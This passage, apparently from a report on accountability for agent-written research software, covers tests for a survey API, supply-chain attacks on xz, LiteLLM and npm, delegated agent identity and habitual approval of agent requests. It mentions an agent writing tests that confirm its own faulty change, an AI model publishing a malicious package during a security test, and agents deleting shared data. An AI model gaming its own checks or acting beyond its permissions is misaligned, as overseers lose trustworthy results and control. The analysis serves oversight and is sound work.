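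Some authors couldn't carefully review the code even with unlimited time. Barnes can't review JavaScript line by line without first learning the language. Ewels was in a similar position with Rust, and Seqera says Claude drove most of RustQC's architectural decisions, so the developers couldn't truthfully make JOSS's statement as worded. The same difficulty appears in rOpenSci's policy, where one example of a good disclosure comes from authors who used AI to write an algorithm in C because they were "not very proficient" in that language. They can test the algorithm, but it is hard to see how they could carefully review the code.

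JOSS might reasonably reply that "reviewed" and "validated" include testing, and that scientists have never read all the code they rely on. Members of a large project trust one another's work, and hardly anyone reads the libraries they install. But a colleague who wrote a module can usually explain it, and users of a popular library report its faults. A new agent-written package may have neither a colleague who can explain it nor other users to report faults. QIIME 2's *Announcing a draft AI policy*, from the maintainers of a package for biological data, likewise says that code from the latest agents is often highly workable but still needs a human engineer to scrutinize it carefully to make sure its results are accurate.

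Authors can therefore honestly confirm a thorough review of a small package, but usually not of a large one, if thorough means that someone read and understood all of it. A rule that requires the confirmation anyway puts honest authors at a disadvantage, because they must admit that their review was incomplete, while less careful authors will simply say theirs was thorough. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues also suggests that authors may sincerely feel confident without having checked much.

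A more specific statement would be easier to make truthfully. Authors could list which files a person had read, which parts they had only tested, and what they had compared the results with. Reviewers could then spend their time on the untested parts, and users could decide whether the package was safe for their purpose. pyOpenSci's request for a description of the human review comes closest to this kind of statement.

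### Tests for the survey API

Any one of three simple tests would have caught the dropped records in the survey example. The third test uses ten invented people, three of whom are positive, including one with no postcode.

| Test | Right result | Result after the update | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count records in and out | 10,000 in, 10,000 out | 10,000 in, 9,000 out | An engineer, with the survey team's list of valid reasons to remove a record |
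| Run the old and new code on the same data | 12.0% from both | 12.0% from the old code, 10.4% from the new | An engineer, who must keep the old version |
| Run the code on ten invented people | 3 of 10, or 30.0% | 2 of 9, or 22.2% | The survey team, to choose the people; an engineer, to write the test |

The count is the easiest test to write. Cleaning code needs to remove some records, such as duplicates, so the test must allow for valid removals. The survey team should control the list of valid reasons, because if the agent could add "no postcode" to it, the test would pass and the error would remain.

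Comparing the old and new estimates requires a decision about how large a difference to accept. It would be a mistake to use three standard errors, as Zhou did for Cygnus X-1. For two separate surveys of 10,000 and 9,000 people, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000 + 0.104 × 0.896 / 9,000) ≈ 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points

The fall of 1.6 points is about 3.5 standard errors, so the test would only just catch it. With a quarter as many people, the fall would be about 1.75 standard errors and the test would miss it. But the old and new code process data from the same people, so any change in the estimate must be due to the code, not to chance. Someone should explain it before the institute releases the new version.

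The count and the comparison catch different mistakes. If the people without postcodes had been typical of the rest, only the count would have revealed that they were missing. If the update had kept every record but misread some positive results as negative, the count would have passed and the comparison would have failed.

The ten invented people expose the faulty code only because one of them has no postcode. An engineer who had never seen the survey might give all ten a complete address, and the faulty code would then pass. A falsification test could reveal this gap: someone would deliberately add a line that drops people without postcodes and see that no test fails. But someone must first think of postcodes, and the survey team is much more likely to do so than an engineer or an agent that has seen only the code.

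Some of the more general tests would have missed the fault. The code returns 10.4% every time it runs. It also gives the same total if someone splits the survey in half and combines the results, because it drops the same people either way. And 10.4% is well within any sensible limits for the share of people with a common disease.

An agent could write all three useful tests in a few minutes, but the institute shouldn't let it write them as part of the same update. An agent that deliberately removes incomplete records may well write a test to confirm that they are gone. The tests need to exist before the update, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them without a person's approval. The engineer who set the agent's permissions was therefore responsible for protecting the tests, the survey team for saying which records mattered, and the maintainer for making sure that no update went out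 while a test was failing.

The three research groups that used the figure couldn't run most of these tests, because they never saw the individual records. They could have checked for sudden changes. For example, a script that fetches a percentage every night could stop when the figure moves by more than a percentage point. The institute could make this easier by returning the number of records along with the percentage. A drop from 10,000 people to 9,000 in a survey that had already finished would be much harder to overlook than a drop from 12.0% to 10.4%.

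## Releasing and maintaining packages that others install

The institute runs the survey API itself, so it can correct the figure for everyone by fixing one copy of the code. With most research software, people install copies on their own computers, so its maintainers can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

### From the repository to a stranger's computer

Suppose the institute also publishes its cleaning code as a Python package called survey-clean. For each release, an automated workflow on a service such as GitHub Actions copies the code from the repository, runs the tests and builds the package as a file that an installer can unpack. It then uploads the file to a public package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.

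The registry accepts the upload if it comes with a valid publishing credential, often a token that works like a password until someone cancels it. In its *Incident Report* (2026), PyPI recommends trusted publishing instead, in which the registry gives a short-lived credential to one workflow, so a thief has little time to use it. Usually no person looks at a release before the registry makes it public.

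Other packages may depend on survey-clean, and further packages may depend on those:

```
clinic-planner          a health authority's analyst installs this
└── epi-model           the author of clinic-planner chose this
    └── survey-clean    the author of epi-model chose this
        └── geo-codes   the institute's agent chose this
```

The analyst chose clinic-planner and also received the three packages it depends on, epi-model directly and the other two indirectly. If epi-model accepts "survey-clean 2.0 or later" and the institute releases the faulty version 2.1 on Monday night, an analyst who reinstalls clinic-planner on Tuesday will plan clinics around 10.4% instead of 12.0%. That analyst may never have heard of the institute.

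A lock file would prevent this for a while. It lists the exact version of every package, with a checksum (a short code calculated from the package's contents), so the installer keeps fetching 2.0 until someone changes the list. But update bots such as GitHub's Dependabot propose that change automatically, and projects often merge it without reading it.

### What in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore record

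Programmers have built several systems to show where a package came from. The three best known fit together.

With in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps of a release and who may carry out each one. The person or workflow that carries out a step signs a record of the command and the checksums of the input and output files. A user can then confirm that an authorized party performed every step and that nobody swapped the files between steps. in-toto also provides a general format for attestations, which are signed statements about software.

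SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses that format to describe a build. For survey-clean 2.1, the attestation would give the package's checksum, the build service, the repository, the workflow and its settings. At Build Level 2, a hosted service produces and signs this record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds, so that one cannot insert files into another or access the signing key. SLSA's newer Source Track covers the step before the build, recording whether branch protection was on, whether the change met the review requirements, and which accounts took part.

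The workflow signs the attestation through Sigstore. It proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, and it signs with a temporary key. Sigstore then adds an entry to a public log. Nobody has to guard a permanent signing key, and anyone can search the log for releases signed in a project's name.

All these records could be accurate for survey-clean 2.1 even though its code drops 1,000 people. They show that the institute's workflow built the right commit and that a maintainer's account had approved it, but not whether anybody understood the change.

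An attack in May 2026 showed that valid records can also accompany malicious software. Attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and every file carried a genuine attestation because the attackers' code was running inside TanStack's release workflow. Several reports described the attestations as Level 3. The SLSA project (2026) disputed this, since the build service had not isolated builds from one another and npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2, but it accepted that no check on the attestations alone would have exposed the attack. One clue was that both workflow runs ended in failure after a test caught a problem, though by then they had published the packages. InfoQ (2026) reported that TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers rather than from its own alerts.

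Provenance is more useful against an impostor who uploads a package from somewhere else, because they can't produce an attestation from a repository they don't control. But users benefit only if their installers check for the attestation.

### Three attacks through trusted access

xz is a compression library that Lasse Collin maintained as what he called an "unpaid hobby project". According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending helpful patches in October 2021. In 2022 other accounts, probably fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the project, even after he mentioned long-term mental health problems. By the end of that year Jia Tan could merge changes, and from March 2023 they published releases.

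On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of xz with a hidden back door that let an attacker run commands on some servers without logging in. The script that activated it was in the release file but not in the repository, so someone who reviewed only the repository would have missed it. The back door targeted sshd, a program for logging in to remote computers. Sshd's developers hadn't chosen to use xz, but some Linux distributions had modified sshd to load a systemd library that loaded xz.

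Andres Freund, a database developer, found the back door while investigating slow logins and alerted Debian on 28 March, 33 days after the release. Debian returned to an older version the same day and later rebuilt the machines that build its packages. Collin took back control of the project's website. The compromised version never spread widely. The attacker was a maintainer to whom Collin had deliberately given trusted access.

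Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself), stole maintainers' credentials from infected machines and used them to publish infected versions of other npm packages. The developer Daniel Pereira raised an early alarm, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Supply Chain Wormable?* (2025). GitHub, which runs npm, reports in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it was first notified on 14 September 2025. Nine days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported over 500 compromised packages in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). GitHub removed the packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm, but owners had to replace their stolen credentials. An evolved version was spreading by November, according to a Western Australian government notice, *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025).

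The 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use language models from many companies, began with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised. LiteLLM's release process ran Trivy without pinning its version. The company's chief executive and chief technology officer explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the scanner ran in the same environment as LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials and could read them. On 24 March the attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They put nothing in the main branch of LiteLLM's repository, so code reviewers had no chance to object.

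An engineer at FutureSearch was the first to notice the malware in LiteLLM, after a plug-in for the code editor Cursor installed the package as an indirect dependency and the engineer's machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) attributes the crash to a bug in the malware, so better-written malware might well have gone unnoticed for longer.

PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 2 hours 32 minutes after it. Dholakia and Jaff wrote that the versions were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's timeline is better evidence because PyPI controlled the downloads. It counted more than 119,000 of them, well over the early estimate of 47,000 in LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 2, 2026*. That is about 780 a minute, against a usual rate of about 1,700 for all versions together:

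119,000 downloads / 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute, and 780 / 1,700 ≈ 46%

PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs simply fetch the newest version.

LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials, paused releases, hired outside investigators and, six days later, published a clean version from a rebuilt release process. Everyone who had installed a bad version had to assume that the attackers had every password and key on the machine. The computing centre of Middle East Technical University was among those that passed the warning on to their users, in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Such clean-ups take time even at a well-staffed company. The TanStack attack reached Grafana Labs on or after 11 May, and the company finished its internal investigation on 27 May and also paid for an independent audit, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom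 incident* (2026).

Accountability failed in a different way each time. Collin had nobody to help him judge a volunteer he badly needed. Shai-Hulud put maintainers' names on releases they hadn't made. LiteLLM's developers had a duty to fix their weak release process, but their users had no practical way to know it was weak. Freund and the FutureSearch engineer had no duty to check the packages. They investigated because something was slow or had crashed, and a package that returns 10.4% without slowing down or crashing gives nobody that reason to investigate.

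### When an agent publishes releases or picks dependencies

An agent that holds a publishing token is exposed in the same way as LiteLLM's scanner environment, because any package it installs and runs while working may be able to read the token. Trusted publishing removes the token, but developers quoted by InfoQ called it a double-edged sword because a compromised workflow can still obtain permission to publish every package tied to the repository. If a merge starts the release workflow, an agent that can merge changes can therefore cause a release without holding any credential. To find out whether its agent can publish, an institute should check what the agent can trigger as well as which credentials it has.

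The registry's records do little to distinguish a release that an engineer planned for a month from one that an agent made overnight, since both come from the same workflow and bear the same identity. Unplanned releases are also a practical concern, since an Anthropic model has already published a malicious package to PyPI during a security test. The effort of making a release limits how often people do it, but an agent could release survey-clean every night. If the package's users behave like LiteLLM's, nearly half of them might install each version the next day.

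Adding a dependency brings in code that the reviewer won't see, along with whatever that code depends on, yet it looks less risky because it adds only a line to the diff. An agent may add a package halfway through a task because it solves the immediate problem, without checking who maintains it as an engineer might. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most of its malware arrives in new packages, some with names very similar to those of popular ones. An agent that gets a name slightly wrong could install one of these.

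The institute could let the agent install packages from an approved list and require a person to add new ones to it. This would slow the agent down, though new dependencies should be rare in a mature tool. Agents could also help with abandoned dependencies, which are tedious to deal with and which people tend to put off. Participants in an October 2025 workshop on open source at Carnegie Mellon University discussed agents that warn developers about these dependencies and possibly replace them.

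### What maintainers owe their users

Most open-source licences disclaim all responsibility for the software. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Sharma, Bock and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a workshop of 24 researchers and practitioners, reports an argument that maintainers still have a "weak accountability" to people who depend on their work. On this view, users can expect the software to be usable at least to some degree. If it comes with a default password, for example, they should be able to change it. They might also expect to see how the project develops its software.

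Maintainers are accountable to their users in a weaker sense than Bovens's. Users can complain in public, leave, or ask for an explanation, but they can't make a volunteer give one. Apart from legal duties such as those the EU's Cyber Resilience Act places on organisations that support open-source projects, the expectation that maintainers will answer to users depends mostly on the maintainers' conscience.

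Bartsch, Lother and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers’ Perceived Code Accountability*, interviewed 26 developers of open-source AI software and found that they felt accountable even without formal rewards or penalties. This sense of accountability was associated with better code, but it also discouraged people from taking part. Asking more of volunteers could therefore leave users with fewer but more careful maintainers.

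In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, the creator of Cobra and Afero, two libraries for the programming language Go, describes falling behind on maintaining both. Cobra, which is part of hundreds of thousands of other tools, had 118 open pull requests, and its creator had not meaningfully reviewed one in months. Afero had a reported security flaw that had been open since June 2025, which the maintainer discovered only while writing the essay. The maintainer asks whether publishing code really creates an obligation to maintain it indefinitely.

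Someone who gives away a program has not promised to maintain it for life. But a maintainer who knows that others depend on a package can reasonably owe them honesty about whether anyone still maintains it. In the survey example, a notice that survey-clean no longer had a maintainer would give epi-model's author a reason to find a replacement.

### When the operator of an agent-built package loses interest

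Volunteers have always abandoned some of their packages. The last release stays on the registry and people keep installing it, until eventually a change in another package breaks it or someone finds a security flaw that nobody will fix. The neglected account's publishing credentials may also remain valid, so anyone who steals them could publish a new release.

An agent-built package may also have no former author who can explain the code. The operator might remember only what they asked for.

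An agent that keeps working may also hide a maintainer's loss of interest. The creator of Cobra set Google's coding agent Jules to work on two smaller projects and then went on a cruise. Jules kept submitting changes under the maintainer's name. By the end of the trip, more than 120 pull requests were waiting, but they contained only about five distinct changes. Nothing reached users, because Jules couldn't merge its own work. If it had been able to merge and release, both projects would have looked active even though nobody was in charge of them.

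Agents could make abandoned packages much easier to rescue. A new maintainer can ask an agent to explain unfamiliar code, repair it and update its dependencies, work that might once have taken weeks. This should work well for a tool like RustQC, since anyone can compare its results with those of the programs it replaced. It would work less well for survey-clean, because only the survey team knows who belongs in the figure.

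Sharma and colleagues also mention "sunsetting agents", which would help people leave a project by documenting their work, passing on what they know, writing a guide to alternatives and perhaps telling users. Such an agent needs an operator who decides to leave, but many people just stop answering messages.

### Waiting, approval, successors and pay

None of the usual remedies would have dealt with every case.

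| Remedy | xz | Shai-Hulud | LiteLLM | Survey error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users wait three days before updating | No; discovery took 33 days | Probably, for most users | Yes; PyPI blocked it within three hours | No; nobody is looking for it |
| A person approves each release | No; the attacker could approve | Probably | Probably | Only if that person checks the figures |
| The maintainer names a successor | No; the successor was the attacker | No | No | Perhaps, if the operator has left |
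| Someone pays for maintenance | Perhaps | Probably not | No; a company already ran it | Perhaps |

A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore very recent releases. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 23, 2026* recounts the debate over the idea. In ten prominent attacks that William Woodruff examined, attackers usually had less than a week before someone detected them. Woodruff estimated that waiting would cut users' exposure by 80% to 90% at no cost. Cal Paterson objected that people who wait are free-riding on those who don't, who become unpaid testers and get hacked first. Woodruff answered that security companies do the testing, because they make money by finding malware quickly.

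That is a good answer for malware. But no company makes money by checking whether a health survey has dropped respondents who have no postcode, so the fault in survey-clean would still be there after a three-day wait. Waiting would help only if somebody tested the results during that time, and the institute could do that before the release instead.

Waiting also delays urgent repairs. GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot's routine updates in July 2026 but exempted security updates, which seems a sensible compromise. Paterson would rather have the registry hold every release for a few days and notify the project's maintainers. That would have alerted LiteLLM's developers to two unauthorized releases before anyone could install them. Woodruff agreed that this would be better but thought it would be hard to take instant publishing away from people who are used to it.

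Requiring a person to approve each release is probably the most useful rule for agents. Since May 2026, npm has let projects turn on staged publishing, which keeps a release uploaded by a workflow unavailable until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. The agent can do all the preparation but can't publish alone. A tired maintainer could still approve a release without looking at it, so the approval request should include a short summary of what changed in the results, such as the number of records returned.

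The registries can't do this checking themselves. npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and GitHub calculates that wrongly flagging 1% of them would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. A second approver in each project would have made Jia Tan's work harder, but many projects have only one active maintainer.

Naming a successor in advance addresses abandonment, but the successor may be malicious. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* describes the xz attack as inserting "a corrupt maintainer". Collin chose that successor while exhausted and under pressure from strangers. A laboratory can choose one earlier, from people it has met, and require a second person's approval for releases during the first year. It could also name a department instead of a doctoral student who will soon leave. Successors still lose knowledge, and the workshop's participants warned that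 the third generation of maintainers may never learn things that the second didn't care about. If nobody suitable will take over an agent-built package, the operator should withdraw the agent's right to publish and mark the package as unmaintained. Old analyses will still run with the last version, and new users will know to look elsewhere.

Paying maintainers would address the lack of time that causes many of these problems. In *What's Left to Own When the Code is Easy*, a maintainer at Medic, which develops software for community health workers, repeats an argument that people who maintain critical open software should be funded as essential workers. The creator of Cobra received support from one funding scheme, the Secure Open Source Fund, but notes that it covers about 200 projects and that all such schemes together reach thousands, while GitHub hosts over 420 million repositories. This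 comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because hardly anyone depends on most of those repositories. Still, even Cobra and Afero, which are widely used libraries, had long queues of unread changes.

Money doesn't guarantee a careful release process. LiteLLM had a company behind it and still left its credentials where a scanner could read them, although having staff and a budget surely helped it recover in six days. A small grant could also encourage companies to treat volunteer communities as service providers, which Sharma and colleagues report is a common mistake.

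Research funders could pay to maintain the packages that most of their grant holders install. To identify these packages, they would have to check what software people's computers load, including indirect dependencies, because papers mention so little of it. Funders should pay for a person's time as well as an agent's subscription, because an agent can keep survey-clean compatible with every new version of Python for years while the package could still be dropping the same 1,000 people.

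## Running shared research services under a named person's authority

A researcher who installs survey-clean can stay on version 2.0 after the faulty 2.1 comes out, but everyone who calls the survey API gets whatever the institute is running at the time. An agent that operates such a service can change what people receive without changing any code, for example by editing a setting, submitting a job, restarting a failed run or deleting records that others are using. These actions take effect at once, and there is usually no pull request where someone could object.

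Agents already do much of the work on some shared research computers. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) examines a Harvard cluster of linked computers from 7 July to 1 August 2026. People who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of the cluster's users but accounted for 55.8% of its jobs. The researchers also found a server that exposed the cluster to the internet without a password. Per user, agents issued more than five times as many forced-deletion commands as people did. People who use agents may do different work from those who don't, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the agents. But a bad command on a shared system can hurt other users. *AI Coding Agents*, guidance from the University of Southern California's computing centre (USC CARC), warns that an agent could delete the wrong directory or slow the login computers for hundreds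 of users.

A database can prevent some of this damage. In *DataJoint 2.0*, Yatsenko and Nguyen (2026) describe their company's database system, which stores how each result derives from earlier data and does not keep a result whose source record is missing. After a bad change, this would help people identify which results to recalculate. It would not necessarily stop a cleaning step from leaving out people without postcodes, because somebody would first have to write a rule against that.

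Many computing centres use an arrangement called delegated identity, in which an agent acts under a named user's account and that user answers for what it does. The agent can do only what the user could do.

### One job, from login to log

PegasusAI Studio, a website for building and running scientific workflows on shared computers, takes this approach. A workflow is a chain of computing jobs. Software called Pegasus plans each workflow, and a scheduler called HTCondor assigns its jobs to computers (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*). Agents help users write the workflows and repair them when they fail.

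Suppose a scientist wants an agent to fix and rerun a failed workflow. The scientist signs in with a university account through CILogon, a service that lets websites accept logins from many institutions. Studio then starts a separate environment for the scientist and creates a new HTCondor token that proves the scientist's identity to the scheduler. The agent runs inside this environment under the scientist's account. It can use the token and the scientist's files but has no permissions that the scientist lacks.

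By default, the agent can read the records of the failed run and edit the workflow's files without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the scientist's home folder, because a change there could loosen the agent's own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the scientist has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Once the scientist agrees, the agent submits the jobs with the token, and the scheduler records them as the scientist's.

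Studio's own records always include usage figures, such as how long the agent's tool calls took, and what happened after each failed run. They include the conversation and the agent's commands only if the user has opted in. This protects privacy, since a conversation might include unpublished ideas. If the scientist has declined, however, an investigator could find out which jobs ran and whose they were, but would have trouble reconstructing what the agent did beforehand.

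### What the case studies found

In one case study, a user and an AI agent reproduced the Event Horizon Telescope's image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. The first two runs failed while the system was copying in files, because three of the four containers (packages holding the old software that the analysis needs) didn't exist. When the user asked why the runs had failed, the agent found the cause in the job logs. With the user's approval, it rebuilt the containers, fixing three more problems along the way, including a broken download link. It then tested each container and resubmitted the workflow. The third run finished without a failure less than an hour after the first had failed, and the user had typed only two messages.

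| Workflow | Problem on the way | Jobs completed in the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the M87 black hole | Missing containers | 55 of 55 |
| Short-range weather forecasts from radar | Three faults, each hiding the next | 86 of 86 |
| Gravitational waves from merging black holes | Studio's form sent a list in a format the program didn't accept | 350 of 350 |
| Brain responses to faces | A container that failed on some of the computers | 127 of 127 |

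The evidence is observational. Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves, and most users so far have been Studio's developers or collaborators who already knew Pegasus. Nobody has compared how long these repairs took with how long they would have taken without Studio. The developers have also packaged Studio for universities to run on their own clusters, using a system called Open OnDemand. They tried that version with three test users on a three-node cluster, but no production site had used it.

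A run can finish every job and still produce a wrong answer, as with the faulty survey update. The gravitational-wave workflow also passed some scientific checks, which is better evidence that its results were sound.

The case studies also show that the agent's jobs carried the user's identity, as the designers intended. None of them involved a dispute over who did what, which would be a much harder test of the records.

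### Stricter limits at GlueX

GlueX is a particle-physics experiment at Jefferson Lab, a US government laboratory. In *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data*, Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) propose giving agents there much less freedom than they have in Studio. An agent could search widely for data and documents but would get no database passwords or general command-line access. It could change things only by calling a supported API with a fixed set of operations. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, would check whether the agent had permission.

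The agent could propose a correction to the data or request an approved analysis, but it could not approve a calibration, publish the experiment's results, delete managed data or change who has access. For each change, it would use a short-lived credential that named both the person and the agent and covered only a specific action on a specific target. A person would also have to approve the exact proposal for any consequential change, so the agent couldn't get approval for one and then make another.

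Afterwards, the system would keep an action record naming the person, the agent, and the versions of the tools and policies in force. A second file, the context manifest, would list the data and documents the agent had received. Panta and colleagues don't think keeping full prompts is always desirable, provided an investigator can reconstruct what the agent knew and which rules applied.

These proposed boundaries would take work to build and maintain because somebody must anticipate each operation an agent may need. The agent that repaired the M87 workflow had to fix old software in ways nobody had listed in advance, which would have been difficult with a fixed set of operations. The restrictions would be much less of a burden for a service like the survey API, which does the same few things every night.

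### Recording results as well as actions

An action record can show who ran an analysis without showing what anyone later concluded from it. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents' logs include scientific claims and artifacts such as datasets, drafts and versions of code. Each claim would have its own entry, linked to its evidence and the result of any check.

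In the proposal's example, an agent writes in a draft that a new method raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log shows a smaller improvement or none. A conventional log might contain both numbers among hundreds of model calls. Under the proposal, a reviewer could search for claims that failed a check and go straight to the mismatch. If someone later found a claim to be wrong, the log would record that verdict alongside the original entry.

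For the health survey, GlueX's action record could be used to trace the faulty update back to the person who had authorised it. The links proposed by Yin and colleagues could be used to trace the 10.4% figure forward to the paper, the disease model and the advice about clinics. That would make corrections much easier, but only if the three research groups had recorded their use of the figure compatibly. Yin and colleagues have not yet tested whether such logs save reviewers time. They also acknowledge that each field would have to decide which objects are important enough to record.

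The two kinds of record can share an entry. This invented one is for the night the agent published the wrong figure.

```
time             2026-11-16 23:42:07 UTC
person           j.moreau
agent            survey-agent, session 8f21
versions         model 4.1; publishing tool 2.3; access policy 7
credential       may publish health-survey estimates; expires 23:50
action           publish_estimate
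inputs           survey file a91c; cleaning code 2.1
approval         proposal 417; shown 23:41:54; approved 23:41:58
outcome          succeeded
claim            10.4% of respondents tested positive
evidence         output table e30b; 9,000 records
check            record count against survey file: not run
```

The fields down to "approval" mostly follow the GlueX proposal, and the last three follow Yin and colleagues. If another agent had requested the action, the entry would also need that agent's identity and a reference to its task, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends.

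An investigator could learn from this entry that nobody had compared the record counts and that Moreau approved the change four seconds after seeing the request. The short interval gives the investigator a reason to ask whether Moreau had studied the new figure beforehand, though it doesn't prove carelessness. The investigator would have no such reason if the entry said only "approved".

### When the agent and the user share a name

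Computing centres have mostly made users responsible for what their AI agents do. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* makes users accountable for whatever an agent does under their account, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". LUMI's *AI agent guide*, for users of a European supercomputer, also makes the user responsible and adds that the agent cannot be held accountable.

There are good reasons for this rule. The centre always knows whom to contact, and users have a reason to supervise their agents. The user also chose to run the agent, and users have long been responsible for the scripts they run, even when the scripts do something unexpected.

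But the rule makes it easy to check only the account name. Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell agents from people by account, because both used the same accounts. They had to trace which program had started each process on the login computers, and they excluded processes they couldn't classify. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the same problem in other services, where an agent's request often looks identical to one its user made directly.

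This matters for fairness as well as for repairs. A user who deliberately deleted a colleague's data could blame an agent, while a user whose agent deleted it might be unable to prove that. If the centre can't tell which happened, it can't decide whether to discipline someone or change the agent's settings. The account holder may also have neither acted nor run the agent, which is what the Fedora contributor said after an agent misused their account.

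A token that names both the person and the agent would largely solve the problem of telling them apart. Existing standards allow an access token to include an "act" (actor) field that identifies the agent, alongside the name of the user who delegated the work. Studio's HTCondor tokens already carry the user's identity, so adding the agent's would keep the responsible person's name and make the scheduler's log more informative. This wouldn't identify agents that users ran outside the approved system with an ordinary login.

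The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* goes further and bans agents from taking repeated actions unless a person approves each one. An agent may not, for example, keep changing code and resubmitting jobs until it reaches a goal. Zheng and colleagues argue that a complete ban would be hard to enforce because agents use the same commands as people, and Arizona's narrower ban has the same weakness. The policy seems to allow for this difficulty, since it requires users to help investigators reconstruct what an agent did.

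### Approval by habit

Approval gives a person control only if they consider the request, and many people don't. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. The company also tested 1,053 paid participants by having one request per session display a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

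The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode, its automated alternative, the default for many customers. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, supports the general finding. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

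Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness alone doesn't seem to make people careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar habit in code review, where approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as people reviewed more pull requests from agents.

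Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. The user had let actions proceed automatically in 80 of these, and the request didn't give enough information in 31, with some reports in both groups. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but allows the agent to run anything in that file.

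People appear to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, against 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections surely reflect preferences about how to do the work rather than safety concerns, but users must at least have looked at the plan. This supports Studio's design, which requires approval for each workflow submission but lets the agent make routine edits. Approval requests should also describe the action's effect. Moreau would have been more likely to stop at "replace 12.0% with 10.4%, using 1,000 fewer records" than at "run publish_estimate".

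Software can check the smaller steps. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The log should show which commands software approved. Otherwise, the user would appear to have considered requests they never saw.

Users should still be responsible for what they approve. Someone who approves a clearly described deletion of a colleague's data should have to explain it. But if a centre asks a scientist to approve 60 obscure commands in an evening and the 58th does the damage, the centre should answer for relying on a safeguard that it had good reason to think would fail. Blaming the scientist alone would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

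### Services that outlast a session or a grant

Studio creates a new token when a user's environment starts, which suits work that begins with a person signing in. But the survey API runs every night, whether or not anyone has signed in. Even agents that people start for a particular job can run for a long time. On the Harvard cluster, agent processes had a median age of 7.5 days, compared with 3.6 days for people's processes.

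Some centres discourage such long-running work. CHTC, the University of Wisconsin's high-throughput computing centre, tells users not to let agents run unattended for long periods and to avoid background services. This is sensible for shared computers used to submit jobs, but it means a standing service has to run elsewhere.

If the institute runs the API under an engineer's account, the service may stop when the engineer leaves and the account closes. Colleagues could keep the account open, but the log would name someone who no longer works there. GlueX's simulation service, MCwrapper, already has a related weakness. It has no account of its own and submits jobs through individual users' accounts, so the record of who requested a simulation depends on staff following conventions.

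A service can instead have its own account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such accounts often have long-lived credentials and permissions that nobody reviews, which are poorly suited to an agent that chooses its actions as it runs. The book recommends short-lived credentials and a delegation that names a person, a task and an expiry date. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar recommendation, that organisations keep a register listing an owner for every non-human account.

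The institute could combine these ideas by giving the API its own account and naming an owner and a deputy in the register. The agent's permission to make changes would expire every 90 days unless the owner renewed it. The owner should have scientific authority over the service, as Panta and colleagues propose for any workflow that agents may run. The owner should also be able to stop the service.

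When the grant ends, the institute can let the agent's permission lapse without turning off the API. The API would keep returning the last checked figure, with its date, and the agent could no longer alter it. The three research groups' scripts would keep working, but someone would still have to pay for the server and respond if the old figure proved wrong. The institute should do both, because the project team may no longer exist. If it doesn't want to, it should announce a closing date for the API while someone can still answer users' questions.

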